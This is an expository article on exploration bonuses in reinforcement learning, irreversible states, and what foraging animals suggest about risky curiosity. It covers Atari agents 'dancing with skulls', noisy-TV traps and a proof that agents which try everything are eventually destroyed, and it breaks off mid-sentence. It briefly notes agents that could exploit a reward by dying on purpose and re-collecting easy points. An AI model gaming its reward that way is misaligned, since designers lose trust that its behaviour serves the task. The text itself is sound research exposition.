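# Exploration bonuses, irreversible states and what foraging animals show about seeking risky novelty

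## How exploration bonuses work and what makes a state irreversible

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that a learning program receives when it reaches something new, rarely visited or badly predicted. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers developed exploration bonuses mostly in video games, which restart after a failure, so a program that walks off a ledge in search of novelty loses only a few seconds. Many failures outside games can't be undone by restarting. A robot arm can push an object off the table and out of reach, and a rover can roll into a crater too steep to climb out of.

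Animals face a harsher version of the same problem. A bird has to explore to find food, but if it explores carelessly, it can starve or be killed by a hawk. Foraging is therefore a natural comparison for designers of curious machines, though the two cases differ in important ways, including the purpose of the curiosity.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it learns by changing that policy to increase its total reward.

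Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17. Discounting can also represent a probability of 1 − γ that the agent will come to an end at the next step, an interpretation that will matter for animals.

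Most experiments divide experience into episodes. An episode is one run of the task, after which a reset returns the world to its starting state. The reset undoes any damage, but the agent keeps what it has learned, an advantage that few learners outside a laboratory have.

An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far can get stuck on a worse action because of early luck. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard illustration of a gambler choosing between slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out 40% of the time and machine B 60%. The gambler tries each once, and only A pays. B's average will stay at zero until he plays it again, and A's can never fall back to zero, so if he always picks the machine with the higher average, he will play the worse machine forever. This happens in 16% of runs. To avoid it, he has to try the machine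 that looks worse, giving up some expected winnings. The tension between trying that machine and playing the one that looks better is called the exploration-exploitation dilemma.

The simplest remedy, ε-greedy, has the agent act at random with a small probability ε. This is enough for slot machines but fails when reward is rare. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that has to push a joystick to steer a toy crane into a ball and move it. Random motor commands mostly miss the joystick, so the reward stays at zero and the robot has nothing to learn from. A robot that instead practised whatever it was currently improving at (first moving its hand, then the joystick, then the crane) learned to move the ball within a few hours.

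### Paying for novelty

An exploration bonus builds that kind of interest into the reward:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The designer sets the weight β. Researchers call the task reward extrinsic and the bonus intrinsic, because the agent generates the bonus from its own record of what it has seen or learned.

The oldest exploration bonuses depend on how many times the agent has taken an action in a given state. After n times, the bonus is 1/n or 1/√n, and the choice between them decides whether the agent explores enough. The typical error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, so after 100 tries an estimate may still be off by something like 0.1. A bonus of 1/√n is also 0.1 at that point, about as large as the error. A bonus of 1/n is down to 0.01, and the agent may already have dropped a good option that gave poor results by chance. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*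 (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The 1/√n bonus does have such a guarantee in worlds small enough for the agent to list every state.

Counting breaks down in richer worlds. A camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice, so nearly every state has a count of zero and looks perfectly new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Their agent trains a density model, a program that gives each image a probability according to what it has seen so far. Write ρ for the probability of an image just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ for the probability of the same image straight afterwards. If the model were really counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of earlier sightings and n the total for all images.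 Two equations with two unknowns give

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

An image whose probability rises from 0.0200 to 0.0297 after one more sighting has a pseudo-count of 2. A familiar image has a large pseudo-count because the formula divides by this rise in probability, which is tiny when the model already knows the image well. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the far side. It then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings, though it stayed well below that number. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a state with no earlier sightings and about 0.05, a tenth as much, for a state with one.

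Other methods don't use an explicit count. Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent for wrongly predicting what follows its action. In random network distillation, the agent predicts the output of a fixed random network. *RLeXplore* (2024), a collection of such methods, groups it with the count-based bonuses because the error tracks how often the agent has visited a state. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before it, which is zero if nothing changed. Bellemare and colleagues proved that for their model information gain never exceeds 1/N, so a bonus proportional to it has the same defect as 1/n.

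All these bonuses reward something that isn't itself the goal, and Yuan points out that they can change which policy is optimal. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a survey with its own comparison of methods, found that intrinsic rewards help greatly where task rewards are sparse and delayed, but can make results worse in ordinary tasks because the agent is no longer learning quite the right thing. A count-based bonus fades only as the agent revisits a state, so the usual defence that bonuses fade doesn't cover states the agent can visit only once.

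### States with no way back

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other, which means it can return to its earlier state after any mistake. Such environments are also called "communicating" or "strongly connected". *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition that, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with a probability above zero. This condition is weak, since a way back that takes a year or works once in a million attempts still satisfies it.

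A state is irreversible when the agent can no longer return to some or all earlier states, whatever it does. Xie and colleagues count a state as reversible if it lies in the same connected part of the environment as the starting states. Under this definition, once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. A supervisor can therefore find the first irreversible state by repeatedly halving the part of the run left to search, which takes about ten questions for a thousand steps.

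A trap is an irreversible state that reduces the reward an agent can get later. *TW-CRL* (2025) defines a trap state more narrowly, as one from which the agent can never reach the goal. Trap states usually have no label and no penalty. If an object slides off the table, for example, the agent receives no reward signal that anything went wrong.

Irreversibility is different from harm. Breaking a vase is both irreversible and harmful. Posting a letter is irreversible, but the sender intended it. Losing a game that can be restarted is neither irreversible nor harmful in the long run, however bad the score. Reversibility depends on the environment, whereas harm depends on what people value, which the reward may leave out. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an imaginary robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room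 and will probably knock over a vase in its path.

The definition also depends on how the state is described. If the description includes a clock, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so even standing still is irreversible. Someone has to decide which differences between states matter before applying the definition.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats a reset as an extra action, available in every state, that returns the agent to the start for a reward of zero. This action lets the agent leave states that would otherwise trap it. If the agent cannot reset, it cannot learn to behave well in states it sees only once.

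### Two doors

Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors it has never opened. One leads to a corridor that loops back to the room, and the other leads to a pit with no exit. The agent gets a bonus of 1 for a door it has never opened and 1/√n for a door it has opened n times. It knows nothing else, so the two doors look equally good.

With resets, each choice is an episode. If there is no task reward, the agent alternates between the doors, so it has fallen into the pit 100 times by about episode 200. The pit's bonus drops from 1 to 0.5 after 4 visits and to 0.1 after 100. If the corridor gives a task reward of 0.2, the agent returns to the pit only when the pit's bonus exceeds 0.2 plus the corridor's own bonus. It stops for good after at most 25 falls, because the pit's bonus is then 1/√25, or 0.2. If the pit also carried a penalty of 1, the agent would stop after a single fall. Either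 way, it ends with a sound policy and has lost only time and points.

Without resets, an agent that falls into the pit stays there. Half of all agents pick the pit on their first move. The other half start with the corridor, but after two trips its door is worth 0.2 + 0.71 = 0.91 while the unopened door is still worth 1, so they open it and fall in. A penalty for falling wouldn't help, because the agent would have to fall in to learn about it. A greedy agent with no bonus that happened to try the corridor first would have kept choosing it and avoided the pit.

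This doesn't justify a greedy policy, because the second door might have hidden a treasure. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem: one action brings high reward for ever, the other brings low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result. They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Sometimes the assumption is implicit in how the agent is scored. If a guarantee compares the agent only with the best possible behaviour from its current state, an agent in Hell scores perfectly, since all its actions are equally bad. They propose letting the agent ask a mentor, a trusted person or policy, for help in unfamiliar situations.

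The doors also show the difference between information gain and the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by knowing something before it acts. Suppose the corridor is worth 10 over the agent's whole future and the pit is worth nothing. An agent that chooses blindly gets 5 on average and an informed one gets 10, so a truthful sign on the door is worth 5. Jumping into the pit gives the agent the same one bit of information as the sign, but that information is worth nothing because the agent has no choice left to use it on. A bonus for information gain would be the same in both cases. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book.

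"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was an early paper to point out that common exploration rules ignore danger. Under ε-greedy, an agent picks its exploratory actions at random, and under R-max, another standard rule, it treats untried actions as if they were the best possible. Neither rule is designed to avoid disaster, which matters more in the physical world than in an Atari game, where there is a limit to how bad the result can be. The paper suggests that more sophisticated exploration might do even more harm, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get into deeper trouble than one that acts at random. Engineers often hard-code an escape, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong.

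The paper also recommended test environments with pitfalls. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, built a set in simulation. In one, a robot has to get past a patch that pulls inward harder than its motors can push. Agents trained without resets got permanently stuck in the patch in 63% of test runs when its size setting was a quarter of the maximum, and in 93% at the full setting. Agents trained with resets stayed out. When the pull was weakened enough for the robot to escape, it never got permanently stuck, but this is true by definition. In a second, more informative test, a robot arm pushed objects off a table equally often with and without a shelf to catch them, so the arm was equally careful in both cases and only the consequences differed. The experiments did not vary the exploration bonus, so they don't show how much a bonus adds to the danger.

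If an agent has a probability ε of entering a trap at each step, its chance of still being free after t steps is (1 − ε)^t. When ε is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. The agent has a chance of staying free forever only if its risk per step shrinks fast enough that the total over all steps is finite. A bonus that keeps sending it to unfamiliar places tends to keep that risk from shrinking.

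### The forager's version

For an animal, the irreversible state is death. An animal constantly uses up its energy reserves and starves if they run out before it finds food. It also faces a hazard, the probability per unit of time that a predator kills it. Exploring uses up reserves and can raise the hazard, and the knowledge gained helps only if the animal survives to use it.

An animal that dies loses everything it could still have gained. Say a bird can expect four more offspring, and an hour in an unfamiliar wood carries a 1% chance of death. The risk lowers the bird's expected offspring by 0.04, so what it finds there has to be worth more than that. A bird that is unlikely to survive the night anyway has less to lose from the same hour, an idea that biologists develop in the energy budget rule.

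The discount factor γ resembles a forager's risk of dying, since a γ of 0.99 suits an agent with a 1% chance of ending at each step. But the designer usually fixes γ in advance and uses the same value in every state. A forager's risk depends on where it goes and what it does, so it can choose a safer place to feed. An agent with a constant γ can take such differences in danger into account only if they also affect its rewards or the states it can reach.

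Evolution selects for offspring, so an animal's curiosity has to help it reproduce enough to make up for the resources it uses. Oudeyer calls the existence of curiosity an apparent mystery, because exploring takes time and energy and brings no obvious benefit for feeding or mating. He answers that an animal often has little idea what kind of action would get it food. It first has to find any reward at all, and it can't do that by searching only among things it already knows are useful. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the idea computationally by judging reward functions on the evolutionary success they bring across environments. Oudeyer takes their experiments as evidence that selection for reproduction alone could produce intrinsic rewards. Taking the same evolutionary view, Barto, Singh and Lewis concluded in *Intrinsically Motivated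 Machines* that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. The pleasure of eating also helps an animal produce offspring, though more directly than curiosity does.

These models show that curiosity could evolve this way, not that it did in any particular species. But if selection did set an animal's appetite for novelty, deaths from exploring helped determine its strength. Bellemare and colleagues, by contrast, chose their β of 0.05 by trying a few values on Atari games.

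## Curious agents in Atari games that keep returning to danger

In one 2018 study, curious agents playing video games learned to avoid dying although nobody rewarded them for it. In another study that year, curious agents kept going back to deadly obstacles they could already get past. The restart after each game helps explain both results.

### Rewarding wrong predictions

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, where an agent's only reward was its own error in predicting what it would see next. Of these environments, 48 were Atari games, and the rest included Super Mario Bros., a juggling task and two 3D mazes.

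One neural network, φ, reduces each screen to a short list of numbers, its features. A second network, f, takes the current screen and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen. When that screen appears, the agent receives the squared distance between the prediction and the actual features:

reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the screen at step t and aₜ is the action. The second network keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so an event that happens often becomes predictable and stops producing a reward. To keep getting rewards, the agent has to find something it can't yet predict.

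The choice of features matters a good deal. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. Inverse-dynamics features did better. They come from a network that learns to identify which action the agent took between two successive screens, so they tend to describe things the agent can affect, such as its character's position. Agents with these features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents that took their features from an untrained random network.

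A random player is easy to beat, and curiosity did poorly in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Still, these agents had never seen a score during training. Burda and colleagues suspect that game design partly explains the agents' success, because designers lay out games so that players who look for new things also score points. In Breakout, for example, each time the ball knocks out a brick, the player scores points and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict.

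### Death as one more transition

Game software normally signals to a learning agent when a game ends. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it reveals information about the task. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive, and 0 once it is dead, will score well at Breakout even though it is not rewarded for breaking bricks. Without the signal, the agent's estimate of future reward continues from the last screen of one game to the first screen of the next. Death becomes "just another transition", which the agent should avoid "only if it is boring".

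The curious agents avoided dying because it returned them to the opening screens, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so their reward stayed low for a while. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life replaces the half-demolished wall with a complete one. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding.

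If an agent expects 10 units of future curiosity reward from playing on and 4 from the opening screens, it loses 6 by dying. This loss depends on what comes after death, which in a game is always the same familiar place. A rover that tips over the rim of a crater gets a view it has never seen before, so its prediction-error reward would be high. If it then lies at the bottom looking at one rock, its reward soon drops to zero, and it ends up with less in total than if it had not fallen. Like the agent that opened the door to the pit, the rover learns this too late, whereas the Atari agent had thousands more games in which to use the lesson.

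*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) raises a related objection to agents that seek entropy, meaning as much variety as possible in their future states and actions. Physically, dying breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which raises entropy, so death ought to attract these agents unless the designer builds in a distinction between the agent and the rest of the world. The usual argument is that they will try to survive because death would end the variety, but as with the curious Atari agents, their caution comes from how the simulation represents death.

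### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a weakness unrelated to death, which is that even a perfect model keeps mispredicting random outcomes. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The agent gets no reward for exploring a corridor it knows thoroughly, so it does better to stay and toss the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

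Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently with enough training.

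In principle, the solution is to reward the agent only for epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, and to ignore aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and never goes away. But an agent that has just made a bad prediction can't easily tell which kind of uncertainty caused it.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) avoided this difficulty in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights, so it always turns the same screen into the same list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce these lists by training on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' lists. It is small for kinds of screen the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar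 ones.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" used images of handwritten digits to test whether the predictor's error falls as it sees more examples of something. The predictor was trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then tested on new images of that other digit. Its error was smaller when the training mixture had contained more examples of that digit. In theory, a sufficiently powerful learner could copy the target network exactly, and the bonus would then vanish even for things the agent had never seen, but ordinary training did not generalize that far.

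With RND, the bonus for watching a coin toss soon fades, because heads and tails are just two screens, each with a fixed target output, and the predictor learns both. A television that kept showing new pictures could still attract the agent, because every picture would be unfamiliar.

### What "game over" costs

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" uses a player called Alice to explain why the RND agent counts novelty that it would find only after the current game ends. Alice is attempting a tricky jump towards what may be a secret room, and she will probably fail and lose the game. Suppose the jump succeeds one time in five, the room is worth 10 units of novelty, and staying on familiar ground is worth 3. If Alice counts only the current game, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and she should stay where she is. If she also counts the new game she can start after failing, and that game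 is worth 2 units, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and she should try it.

Burda and colleagues argue that cutting off the reward when the game ends would make the agent "overly risk averse". They are right about Alice, who only has to replay parts of the game that now bore her if she fails. A bird, or a rover without a rescue team, cannot start over, so for them the calculation that gives 2 is correct.

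The agent keeps two separate estimates of its future rewards, one for points, which stops at "game over", and one for novelty, which continues into the next game. It adds the two together when it learns how to act. The points estimate stops because an agent that counted points across games could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly. Researchers call the point reward episodic and the novelty reward non-episodic.

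The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles across 24 rooms on the first level. Points are so rare that most learning agents had made little progress. The pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues had held the record with 15 rooms. RND agents with no access to points found more rooms when their novelty reward continued after "game over" than when it stopped there, and one run reached 21. When the agents also received points, those whose novelty reward continued still found more rooms, but the gap was smaller and the average scores were similar. One long run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once.

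In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with the RND exploration bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. It scored well below the human average in two other games, averaging −3 against 6,464 in Pitfall! and 8,666 against 69,571 in Private Eye.

The researchers also trained an agent that differed only in its bonus, which was the error in predicting the next screen's features. It scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The software repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so at the boundary the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. One extra step changed the whole screen, which kept the prediction error high, as a television showing random noise would.

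Some later papers use "episodic" in another sense, for a bonus that depends only on what the agent has already seen in the current game. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares such bonuses with global ones, which count everything the agent has ever seen. One test used mazes with lava walls that ended the game on contact. When the maze was always the same, agents with the global bonus earned an average reward of 0.99, and those with the episodic bonus earned 0.83. When every game had a new maze, agents with the global bonus earned nothing, because the bonus treated a position as old if the agent had stood there in an earlier maze. Those with the episodic bonus earned 0.87. Choosing between these bonuses doesn't settle whether an agent should count novelty beyond its own death.

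### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that disappear. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and called it "dancing with skulls".

One tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they make up little of the agent's past experience and the predictor has had little training on them. An agent can stand on a safe ledge indefinitely, but a badly timed jump over a skull ends the encounter at once. Screens showing the character in mid-air above the skull therefore stay rare, and the bonus for them stays high.

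This account fits a record of the bonus from one game, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The researchers matched many of the spikes in the bonus to events on the screen, including eight narrow escapes from enemies and four lost lives. The agent therefore received a bonus for losing lives as well as for escaping.

The two estimates of future reward may explain why the dance began when it did. If the agent loses the game, it forfeits the points it still expected to earn, plus the difference between the novelty ahead of it and the novelty of a fresh start. The expected points give it a reason to avoid danger until it has taken all the points it knows how to get. After that, it expects almost none and has little reason to keep away from the skull. Losing a single life mattered even less, since it neither took away points nor ended the episode.

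An agent can also be reckless in Montezuma's Revenge without any exploration bonus. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), agents that started from positions recorded during human play learned to fetch the key but not to avoid monsters, mostly because the score never goes down when the player dies. In Private Eye, where some objects take points away, the agents became good at dodging them. Hopping over a skull again and again takes skill, unlike blundering into a monster, but the lack of a penalty could still account for part of what the RND researchers saw.

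Their explanation is also incomplete. If the agent approaches the skull because such encounters are rare, the dance should fade, because every jump gives the predictor another example to learn from. It may last because the skull and the character are never in quite the same positions twice. The researchers described the behaviour in a single paragraph and did not report how often it happened, how long it went on or how many lives the agent lost.

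### Newer bonuses

Since then, work on exploration bonuses has focused on raising scores and resisting noise. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made the target network's outputs random. The predictor learns the average of the outputs it has seen. After n visits to a state, the squared error of that average is proportional to 1/n, so the bonus falls roughly as a count-based bonus would. Their agent averaged 8,238 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 5,494 for RND in their own tests. They did not examine how the agent responded to danger.

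In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) rewarded an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. The agent keeps a model of its environment and a second model that estimates how large the first one's error was before its latest update. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error. Television static is as hard to predict after the update as before, so the agent gets no bonus for watching it. In MountainCar, a test in which a car moves along a hilly track, adding a source of noise reduced the range of states visited by 38.5% for RND and 12.4% for the new method. Without the noise, four of the six rival methods visited a wider range of states than the new one. Rewarding improvement does not solve the problem of pits, because an agent's first fall into one may greatly improve its predictions and earn it a large bonus.

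A curious agent can also permanently lose a chance to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. Or it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to rules the agent already knows. An agent that plays can never recover the answer, because no period of silence rules out a later ring.

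Viteri and colleagues proved that a count-based bonus makes playing the best choice whenever the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more. A reward for surprise makes playing the best choice at every discount factor below 1. The proofs concern agents that maximize their bonus perfectly, so this noisy-TV problem doesn't come from difficulty in learning. Better training would only make an agent with one of these bonuses more certain to choose the display.

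Some kinds of intrinsic reward don't lead an agent towards the skulls in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) introduced Wayfarer, an agent that teaches itself skills such as crossing a room and going down a ladder. It learns each skill by being rewarded for moving as far as possible along a slowly changing feature of the game. Two skills it learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also took its character safely past skulls in rooms it had never entered. This is probably because a character has to stay alive to get far, whereas an agent can earn a bonus for reaching a rare screen even if its character dies there. Lintunen and Machado call their evidence for what the skills can do anecdotal, and Wayfarer has never achieved a positive score in Pitfall!.

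### Has anyone measured the attraction?

No published study seems to have counted how often an Atari agent returns to danger with and without an exploration bonus. The closest experiment used a much simpler world. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents on a grid with lava, which killed them and ended the episode, and ice, which made them slip in random directions. They gave the agents different intrinsic rewards and no task reward, and counted deaths over 10,000 steps.

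The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid into the lava while trying to predict where the ice would take it. In theory, its reward for the ice should have faded once it had learned the odds, but it kept treating chance as something it could learn. An agent that sought empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next, never left its starting position and never died. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the one that sought only information gain. This advantage was smaller when Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that had to learn their own description of the world from images.

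So a reward for information can get an agent killed. This agent was drawn to the ice, which happened to be next to lava, whereas the Atari agents seemed to be drawn to the dangerous objects themselves. To find out why, an experimenter could compare the ordinary game with a version in which the skull is just as hard to jump over but harmless. If agents stopped jumping over the harmless skull sooner, that would suggest that deaths help keep the dangerous screens rare, as the RND researchers supposed.

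Other researchers treat unfamiliarity as a warning rather than a reason to explore. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent measures curiosity as the error in predicting the next state but gets no reward for it. A large error lowers the level of risk at which a safety system intervenes, so the car becomes more cautious where its model is poor. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly uses RND's prediction error to steer language models away from unfamiliar outputs.

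This caution has a drawback, because some unfamiliar places are worth visiting. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a penalty for surprise should help only when unpredictable situations are bad in that domain, as they are for a car near erratic drivers, and the learner does not already expect them to be dangerous. Otherwise the penalty would only keep the learner away from things it needs to know.

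Designers can also keep the bonus but restrict where the agent may collect it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) rewards an agent for going where its model is least certain, but only allows policies that would stay within a safety limit even if the most pessimistic plausible model were true. As the agent learns, more policies pass this test and it can explore farther. The safety guarantee depends on several mathematical assumptions about the environment, and the agent needs at least one safe policy before it starts.

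## The proof that an agent which tries everything is destroyed or incapacitated

ActSafe's guarantee depends on its designers' assumptions about the environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that assume almost nothing about their environment and never get a reset. Suppose such an agent explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act as well as possible in any environment. They proved that, under one further assumption, it will eventually either destroy itself by accident while exploring or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

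### Acting well in the end

The agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and its environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The environment doesn't have to be ergodic. In one example, the agent earns a reward only by correctly saying whether the number of the current step is prime or composite.

The value of a policy is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on:

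value at step t = expected (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γₜ is the weight that the discounting gives to that step. Because of the division, the value always lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means the highest possible reward for ever. Write Vₜ for the value of the agent's own policy and V*ₜ for the value of the best policy from the same position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for an agent that learns:

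- Strong asymptotic optimality: V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0
- Weak asymptotic optimality: [(V*₁ − V₁) + … + (V*ₜ − Vₜ)] / t → 0

Both standards require this to happen with probability 1 in every computable environment. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out two times in three and one that pays out one time in three. If it always plays the worse machine at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it can still meet the weak standard, because those steps make up a shrinking share of all steps, but it can't meet the strong standard, which requires the probability of choosing the worse machine to shrink to zero.

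Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent at the bottom of a pit passes. A stricter standard, sublinear regret, compares the agent with the best policy from the very beginning. Regret is the total reward by which the agent falls short of that policy, and it is sublinear if the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no agent can achieve sublinear regret in general environments, because the agent may get stuck in a trap. Cohen and colleagues showed that even the two more lenient standards lead to destruction or incapacitation.

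### Heaven and accessible events

A further assumption, called No Heaven, rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1 in the true environment. The agent may still receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but not at nearly every step that matters to it. Without this assumption, an agent might reach a permanent paradise, where it could safely stop exploring.

The theorem also needs a precise meaning for an event that stays within reach. An event is accessible infinitely often if three things hold:

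- Some situation that a program could recognise keeps recurring for ever.
- From that situation, a fixed plan lasting k steps would cause the event with a probability of at least ε.
- The same ε, which is above zero, applies every time.

For an agent that lives near a cliff, the situation might be standing at the edge, and the plan a single step forward. If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible. This could happen if someone fences off the cliff and every other danger, or if the agent can no longer move.

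Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" once it can no longer get itself destroyed, because a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ordinary ability before that became impossible. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability. They deliberately left "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. The theorem holds for every event, so it holds for whichever definition a reader prefers.

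### Why the agent has to try everything

The central step is the Try Everything lemma. Under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose, to the contrary, that the agent steps off the cliff three times, survives, and never does it again, although it often stands at the edge. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the fourth step off the cliff, after which every reward is the maximum. This world is computable, since it needs only the program for the real world and a counter. The agent never takes the fourth step, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds.

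In the second world, a fourth step would have a value of 1 whenever the agent stands at the edge. Under the No Heaven assumption, the value of the agent's own policy stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap between it and the best policy's value never closes. But a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to close that gap in every computable world, so it can't have stopped at three steps. The same argument works for any other finite number.

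Plans longer than one step need a further argument, because the agent might begin a plan and abandon it. Suppose the agent carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often. It is then one step away from an imagined heaven infinitely often, so by the reasoning above it must also take the last step infinitely often. By induction from one-step plans, the agent completes a plan of any length infinitely often.

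If destruction stays accessible, the agent makes infinitely many attempts at the plan that could cause it. Each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, so its chance of surviving them all shrinks to zero, as it does for an agent that runs the same risk of a trap at every step.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It requires the dangerous situation to recur on a fraction of all steps that does not shrink to zero, so these agents may escape a danger that they meet more and more rarely.

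One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out all his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

### Three agents that explore enough

Cohen and colleagues single out three known agents that meet one of the standards. All three are Bayesian, meaning they give each possible environment a probability and update these probabilities as they learn.

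The Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent picks it infinitely often and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false environment would offer something better, the agent eventually tests whether that better outcome is available. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's value approaches the best value on average, and that its regret is sublinear if it can recover from its mistakes.

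The other two explore for information gain, like several of the agents with exploration bonuses. BayesExp meets the weak standard. It explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold, which falls over time. During a burst, it chooses the actions it expects to change its beliefs most.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, meets the strong standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to consider "expeditions" of every length m. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

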